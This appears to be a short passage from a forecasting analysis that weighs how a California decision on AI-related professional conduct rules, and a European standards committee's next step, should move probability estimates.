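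California's decision should change the forecast only slightly. Approval would add one state and give others a detailed text to copy, but Florida's 2024 comments have been available for more than two years and few states have followed. It would be much stronger evidence if a court threw out a disciplinary case because the state's conduct rules did not mention AI. Such a ruling would show that the existing duties were inadequate, and the belief that they are adequate is the main reason states can wait.

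When the committee finishes its work on the enquiry comments, the forecast for the European standard should fall from 60 per cent to about 15 if the committee announces a second enquiry, or rise to about 85 if the final text goes to a vote or straight to publication by the end of June 2027.
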